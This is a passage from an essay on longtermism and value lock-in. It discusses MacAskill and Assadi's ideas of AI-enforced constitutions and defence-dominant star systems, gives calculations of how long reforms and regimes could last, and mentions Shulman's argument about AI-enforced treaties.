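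The first mechanism MacAskill and Assadi describe is AI-enforced institutions. A dominant government could train an AI to understand a constitution and make enforcing it the AI's goal. It would give the AI control over military and police systems, and store copies in many places so that no single attack could destroy them all. As the AIs enforcing the constitution learned and changed, the government could reload the original to check that they still had the same goals. This would be like asking James Madison what the United States Constitution means instead of relying on later judges. Two countries could enforce a treaty the same way if each could verify what the other's AI systems were built to do.

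The other mechanism does not require a world government. Star systems may be *defence-dominant*, meaning that whoever holds one can keep it even against a much stronger attacker. Attackers would have to reach and hit targets light years away, while defenders could hide behind clouds of dust or threaten to destroy whatever the attackers wanted. If so, the groups that first received star systems could hold them indefinitely, and the initial division would largely determine which values shaped each part of space.

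Earlier changes could last if they influenced these events. A reform that loses a tenth of its remaining effect each century would still have 90% of its original effect if lock-in came after one century, but only 12% after twenty. MacAskill suggests that the American founders may have had a permanent influence, if their liberal values survive long enough to shape AI-enforced institutions.

He also describes how rulers might extend their power in stages. A government that is secure for ten years could use that time to secure another twenty years, then use those twenty to secure another forty. Twenty-seven such stages would last more than a billion years. If each stage had a 90% chance of success, the government would have about a 6% chance of lasting that long. At 99% per stage, the chance would be 76%. A government with a constant 1% chance of falling in each decade would have almost no chance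 of lasting even 100,000 years. The argument therefore requires power to become steadily more secure. MacAskill's mechanisms make that possible, but they depend on forecasts about technology that nobody has tested over even one human lifetime.

The essay *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* objects that even a power that dominated Earth's civilisation for a very long time would face competition from aliens in roughly a billion years. This is a reason to doubt that lock-in could last for ever, but a change that lasted a billion years would still affect ten million centuries. The derivation of S × F uses about the same period as its example of the long-term future.

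One of Shulman's reasons for expecting low risk, that AI systems could enforce treaties for billions of years, also implies that institutions can last that long. Anyone who relies on it therefore can't assume that every improvement in institutions will fade. Someone who instead expects safety to come from settlements scattered across space can consistently believe that civilisation will last while its values keep changing.
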